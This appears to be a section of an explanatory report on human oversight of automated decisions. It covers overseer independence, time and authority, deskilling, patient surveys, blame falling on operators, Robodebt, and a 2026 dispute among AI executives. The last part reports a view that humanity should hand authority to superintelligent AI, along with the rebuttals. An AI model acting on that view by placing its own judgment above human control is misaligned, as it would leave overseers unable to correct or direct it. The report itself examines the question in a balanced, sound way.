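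Information helps an overseer most when it doesn't come from the machine. A hospital could give the overseer the patient's history, or ask two doctors to assess a scan without seeing each other's answers. A second person helps less if each relies on the other. Suppose one overseer catches 60 percent of a machine's mistakes. Two working independently would together catch 84 percent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). But if having a second checker makes each so careless that they catch only 35 percent, together they catch about 58 percent, fewer than one careful overseer would catch alone. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a similar risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

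Overseers also need enough time, which is hard to provide because organisations often buy machines to save time. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient. A hospital that allows its overseers 30 seconds should not expect them to catch mistakes that only a full reading would reveal. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, employees were supposed to review the automated notices. The EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review, partly because managers rewarded volume over accuracy.

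An overseer with enough time may still lack the authority to overrule the machine. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of support. Advisers were officially allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this. Advisers in that position can be blamed for mistakes they had no real power to prevent.

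Overseers can also use their authority for the wrong purpose, and those who share a machine's bias won't see its biased decisions as mistakes. The EDPS describes a 2025 study by the European Commission's research service, in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that discriminated, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

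Overseers need practice at spotting failures, but they get little when a machine rarely fails. Airport security services give screeners practice by inserting fictional images of weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable times. When screeners respond, they learn immediately whether they were right, and their employer learns how many threats they miss. A clinic could similarly insert wrong readings, as long as it removed them before they affected a patient. However, it could only plant the kinds of mistakes it had thought of.

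Most of the evidence for these conditions comes from cases where oversight failed. Robodebt shows that oversight can fail when employees lack time and support, but it doesn't show that more time would have been enough. Nobody yet knows which combination of conditions works for which task, and this is the strongest reason to test each arrangement before relying on it. It also supports Green's proposal to require evidence in advance, even if he is too pessimistic about human overseers.

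### Losing the skill to oversee

Even well-designed human oversight may get worse over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for this in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which the EDPS quotes.

1. An organisation automates a task because a machine does it better than people.
2. People then do the task less often, and lose some of their skill.
3. The organisation still expects them to catch the machine's mistakes and take over when it fails.
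4. The remaining cases are often the hardest ones.
5. So automation leaves people with harder work and less practice at doing it.

Bainbridge wrote that the person monitoring the machine "has been given an impossible task", because nobody can check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly, though she allowed that people might judge whether its decisions were acceptable. "Impossible" is too strong if it means that a less accurate judge can never help a more accurate one. The doctor who was right only 80 percent of the time could still improve on the program by knowing which scans were clear.

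The loss of skill makes even this harder. Suppose the doctor's accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent while the program's stays at 90 and their errors remain independent. They now disagree about 34 scans in 100 instead of 26. The doctor is right about 7 of those instead of 8, and wrong about 27 instead of 18, so the program's mistakes are harder to pick out from the false alarms. A doctor who also becomes less able to tell clear scans from unclear ones could do better by always accepting the program's answer, which would leave little point in having an overseer.

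A Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), suggests that doctors' skills may fade within months of their clinics introducing AI. Before the clinics introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4 percent in examinations done without AI.

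The study compared different patients before and after the change, and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. Differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. The study also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because AI may have helped the same doctors find more growths in the examinations where they used it. The danger to patients is greatest when the AI is unavailable, or when it fails and the doctor no longer notices.

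Losing a skill to automation is more serious when the machine fails often enough, or badly enough, that someone has to step in. Few people can extract a square root by hand, but this rarely matters because calculators rarely fail. In 2009, however, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 lost control of the aircraft after its automatic systems disengaged, and it crashed into the Atlantic. The EDPS attributes this partly to the pilots' reliance on automation and inadequate understanding of it.

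Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations must deliberately invest in keeping overseers skilled. A hospital could have doctors read some scans unaided each week or practise on a simulator, as airline pilots do. This practice would take up some of the time the machine was meant to save. If the machine is more accurate than the doctors, reading real scans unaided may also lead to more mistakes unless the hospital checks those readings afterwards. These drawbacks are likely to be greater for trainees, who still have to learn the skill and may need thousands of scans to do it.

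## Why people want a human in high-stakes decisions

Human overseers catch only some of a machine's mistakes, but most people still want them, especially in medicine. Pasquini's *Appendix* (2026) gives the results of a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults about AI in health care. Sixty percent said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor used AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, 30 percent said they would be comfortable, and 10 percent weren't sure. Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) reported the same share who were uncomfortable, even though AI improved greatly between the two surveys.

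### What Americans told Pew

How much human involvement people want depends on the task. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that 26 percent of respondents would let AI translate for a patient on its own, 52 percent would want a final human review, and 12 percent would want no AI at all. For decisions about insurance claims, only 5 percent would let AI act alone and 46 percent would want no AI. About half or more would accept AI that analysed scans or explained lab results if a person reviewed its work.

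A human reviewer doesn't remove all of the discomfort. When Pew asked about a doctor using AI for diagnosis and treatment, most people disliked the idea, even though the AI hadn't replaced the doctor. Adults under 30 were the most uncomfortable age group, at 68 percent, although younger people tended to trust AI more in the University of Melbourne's international survey.

In the same Pew survey, 53 percent said they had little or no say in whether their doctors use AI. Sixty-three percent wanted more say, and 21 percent were comfortable with what they had (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Forty-six percent did not know whether a doctor had ever used AI in their care. Wanting more say does not necessarily mean wanting a human reviewer, since a patient given the choice might pick the AI.

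Some of the resistance may come from distrust of the organizations handling AI more than from distrust of AI itself. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that at least half of those surveyed had little or no confidence in how insurers, AI companies and the government would handle AI in health care, while only a quarter had that little confidence in doctors. People who expect an insurer to look for reasons to refuse a claim won't feel much safer if one of its employees checks the AI's refusal.

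### What people hope a human will add

*Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article by Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, collects reasons why people prefer human involvement. People may expect a human to prevent bad outcomes, consider their individual circumstances, explain the decision, change it if they object, and take responsibility if it goes wrong. A human reviewer may do only some of these things.

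*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) describes an experiment that did not support the hope that a human will catch errors. In it, 292 people, most of them students in Switzerland, predicted how American pupils had scored on a maths test. Participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the estimates unchanged, while others could adjust them freely.

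| | Could not adjust | Could adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices favouring the model | 66% | 73% |
| Average error of the final predictions, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Confidence in the final predictions (0 to 100) | 41 | 48 |

Letting people adjust the model's estimates made them more willing to use it and more confident in the results, but it also made the results slightly worse. People were also less likely to change the worst estimates. They changed 60 percent of those that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64 percent of the others, and made smaller changes when they did.

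The participants probably could not tell which estimates were worst. They saw the same nine facts about each pupil as the model used, such as favourite subject and family background. The worst estimates were for pupils who did much better or worse than those facts suggested, and nothing on the screen showed which pupils these were. A teacher who knew the pupil might have done better. The "human in the loop" was also a participant trying to win a bonus, not an official checking a decision about somebody else. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people like to keep control than that official reviewers make decisions worse.

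People who worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about them need a reviewer who learns their circumstances. A doctor who looks only at the scan and the program's answer can't do this. But the person who listens to the patient doesn't have to be the one who reviews the decision. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), 52.9 percent of respondents chose a human doctor and 47.1 percent an AI clinic. Telling some respondents that the clinic's staff would interview them for 45 minutes about their lifestyle, values and goals raised the odds of choosing the AI by 27 percent, enough to move someone's chance of choosing it from 50 to 56 percent. Telling respondents that the AI was more accurate than specialists had a larger effect, enough to raise that chance from 50 to 60 percent.

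A human reviewer can explain their own judgement but may not be able to explain the machine's. A doctor who accepts a program's diagnosis without knowing how the program reached it can only guess at its reasoning. The doctor could still honestly tell the patient that the program has a good record on similar scans and that nothing on this scan contradicts the diagnosis. That is a reason to rely on the diagnosis, and it may be all the patient wants.

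Some people want a human because they think they could change a human's mind. They can if the reviewer has time to listen and the power to reverse the decision, which advisers in Poland's job centres often lacked in practice. Appealing to a human can correct mistakes, as when a loan officer changes a decision after seeing a missing payslip, but it can also favour applicants who are charming, persistent or good at arguing.

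### When the nearest person takes the blame

People also want someone to be responsible when a decision goes wrong. A human reviewer gives them someone to blame, but may be the wrong person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, someone with limited control over a system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

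One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators wrongly inferred from another reading that there was plenty. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but engineers had designed a control room where the operators couldn't see what was happening, and managers had ignored repeated problems with the filters that set off the accident.

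The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 is a harder case, because its safety driver was watching a television show. But the car's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode switched off the manufacturer's automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. Prosecutors did not charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver neglected a duty that people perform badly, because their attention drifts when a machine nearly always works.

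Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians' only sign of the malfunction was patients' reports of pain, and that investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about it. Elish studied a few famous accidents and how people talked about them, so the article can't show how often operators take blame that belongs to others.

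Blaming a reviewer makes decisions safer only if the reviewer could have prevented the harm. If a hospital gives doctors 30 seconds to check each scan and only the doctors face consequences for a missed tumour, the hospital has little reason to give them more time. Patients who want accountability would be better protected if the hospital and the software company also faced consequences.

### Whether a doctor's involvement reassures people

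People may not trust an AI's advice more when a doctor helps produce it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same answers to medical questions on topics such as giving up smoking. They told some participants that the answers came from a doctor, others from an AI, and the rest from a doctor and an AI together.

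People rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic when they thought it came from a doctor alone. In the first experiment, someone who saw the doctor label would rate the advice as more reliable than someone who saw the combined label, which named both a doctor and AI, about 58 percent of the time (d = 0.29). The combined label did no better than the AI label. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow the advice if the label said AI had played any part in it, even when it also said that a doctor had revised and supplemented the AI's answers.

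ChatGPT 3.5 wrote all of the advice and a doctor edited it, so the combined label was the accurate one. Participants read other people's questions and did not have to act on the answers. When the researchers offered them a link to the service that had supposedly written the advice, the label made no significant difference to how many saved the link.

The result seems to conflict with Longoni and colleagues' finding that resistance to medical AI disappeared when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. The difference may be who seems to be in charge, since "revised by a doctor" suggests that the AI did the work and the doctor made minor changes. Reis and colleagues mention another study in which people trusted the combination of human and AI significantly more after being assured that humans would make the decisions.

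The source of advice may also matter less than its content. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), people found advice more credible when it supposedly came from a nurse than from AI, but a match with their intuitions made a bigger difference. A doctor's approval might therefore do little to persuade a patient to accept a surprising but correct diagnosis.

### When oversight creates unwarranted trust

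Langer, Baum and Laux worry that a human reviewer can make people trust a system that doesn't deserve it. They imagine two hospitals that use the same program, DocBot, to plan treatments. One lets DocBot decide, and the other has doctors review its plans. Most people would probably prefer the hospital with the doctors.

1. People are more willing to accept an AI's decisions when a human is involved.
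2. They assume that the human can catch errors, explain decisions and change them.
3. In practice, the human may be unable to do any of these things.
4. The human's presence then increases trust without making the system more trustworthy.
5. So a requirement for human oversight can help to spread systems that people should not trust.

The first step is less certain than Langer, Baum and Laux suggest when they call the evidence for it strong. In one experiment they cite, by Reis and colleagues, adding a doctor to the AI made no difference. Sele and Chugunova's results fit the first step better, but their participants were keeping control for themselves.

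The rest of the argument holds wherever a reviewer reassures people. If doctors approve DocBot's plans without reading them, the review doesn't improve the plans, and any extra trust is unwarranted. Researchers could test whether trust depends on how thorough the review is by telling some patients only that a doctor reviews the plans, and telling others how long each review takes and how often it changes anything. If patients trusted the plans less when they learned the review was a formality, they had wrongly assumed it was thorough. If their trust stayed the same, having a doctor involved was enough to reassure them.

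Defenders of human review can reply that accuracy isn't its only purpose. On this view, before the state imprisons someone or cuts off their income, that person has a right to put their case to a human who can understand it and has to answer it. The right doesn't depend on how often hearings change the result, just as an obviously guilty defendant still gets a trial. The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI, similarly holds that a human should make the final decision wherever it affects someone's "life, quality of life, or reputation", if time and circumstances permit (quoted in Sele and Chugunova).

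Sele and Chugunova's participants were mostly enthusiastic about technology, but when asked how often a human should monitor important algorithmic decisions, from never (0) to always (100), their average answer was 75. They may have been willing to give up some accuracy for human monitoring, or they may not have realised that they would have to.

The right to a hearing is a stronger reason for wanting a human in some decisions than in others. When the state sends someone to prison, the sentence is legitimate partly because that person could answer the case against them. A patient having a scan mainly wants to know whether there is a tumour. If a doctor's review meant missing two more tumours in every hundred, few patients would think that being heard was worth it. They could instead let the more accurate program read the scan and then discuss the result with a doctor.

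The reply also doesn't support reviews that are only a formality. Someone who explains their circumstances to an official who can't change the decision has not really been heard. People who care about accuracy and people who care about the right to be heard can therefore agree that such a review is worthless, and disagree only about whether to improve or abolish it.

### What Robodebt removed

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government removes human checks from decisions that need them. The welfare agency had long compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the figures didn't match, officers investigated, for example by asking employers for payslips. From 2016 the agency automated much of this work and left people to prove what they had earned, sometimes years earlier. If they couldn't, the agency often divided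 their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from that.

Suppose a student has no income and claims benefits for 13 fortnights, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13. That is A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The average makes it look as if the student was earning that much while claiming to have no income, and so owes money. An officer with the payslips would see within minutes that there was no debt.

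Everything people hope a human will provide was missing or too weak. The agency sent letters and raised many debts automatically, without an officer first checking the figures. It had also stopped collecting the facts about each person that would have exposed the errors. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won, but the agency neither challenged those rulings in court nor stopped using the method. Human review therefore helped only the people who reached the tribunal. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful, and the next year it agreed to repay hundreds of thousands of people.

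Robodebt's software did simple arithmetic correctly, but people had chosen a bad rule and kept using it after warnings that it was wrong. The case therefore doesn't show that every automated decision needs a human check. A more accurate system might have needed fewer checks, and a careful officer with no power to cancel a debt would not have helped much.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

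In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much decision-making people should hand over to machines. The dispute followed an Axios article, Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, it reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. According to the article, they reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical.

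Executives at rival companies had already spoken against this idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had told the *New York Times* in February that when lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

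Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposed letting AI govern, but thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI do things like drive a car or design a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei's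 reply did not address his earlier remarks.

All of these executives sell AI and have commercial reasons to reassure the public. Their stated positions are closer than they appear in headlines, since none of them publicly defended letting AI govern society. They did not settle which decisions count as governing and which are just tasks. Driving a car is clearly a task. Sentencing a defendant is a task a program could perform, but it is also an exercise of state power.

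Medical decisions are often life-critical, which makes them candidates for handing over to AI according to Amodei's February remark, but most Americans want a human involved in them. Evidence that AI makes fewer mistakes on its own should persuade patients who want a doctor only to catch errors. It is much less reassuring to patients who want someone to listen to them, or who want to know whom they can hold responsible if the treatment goes wrong.
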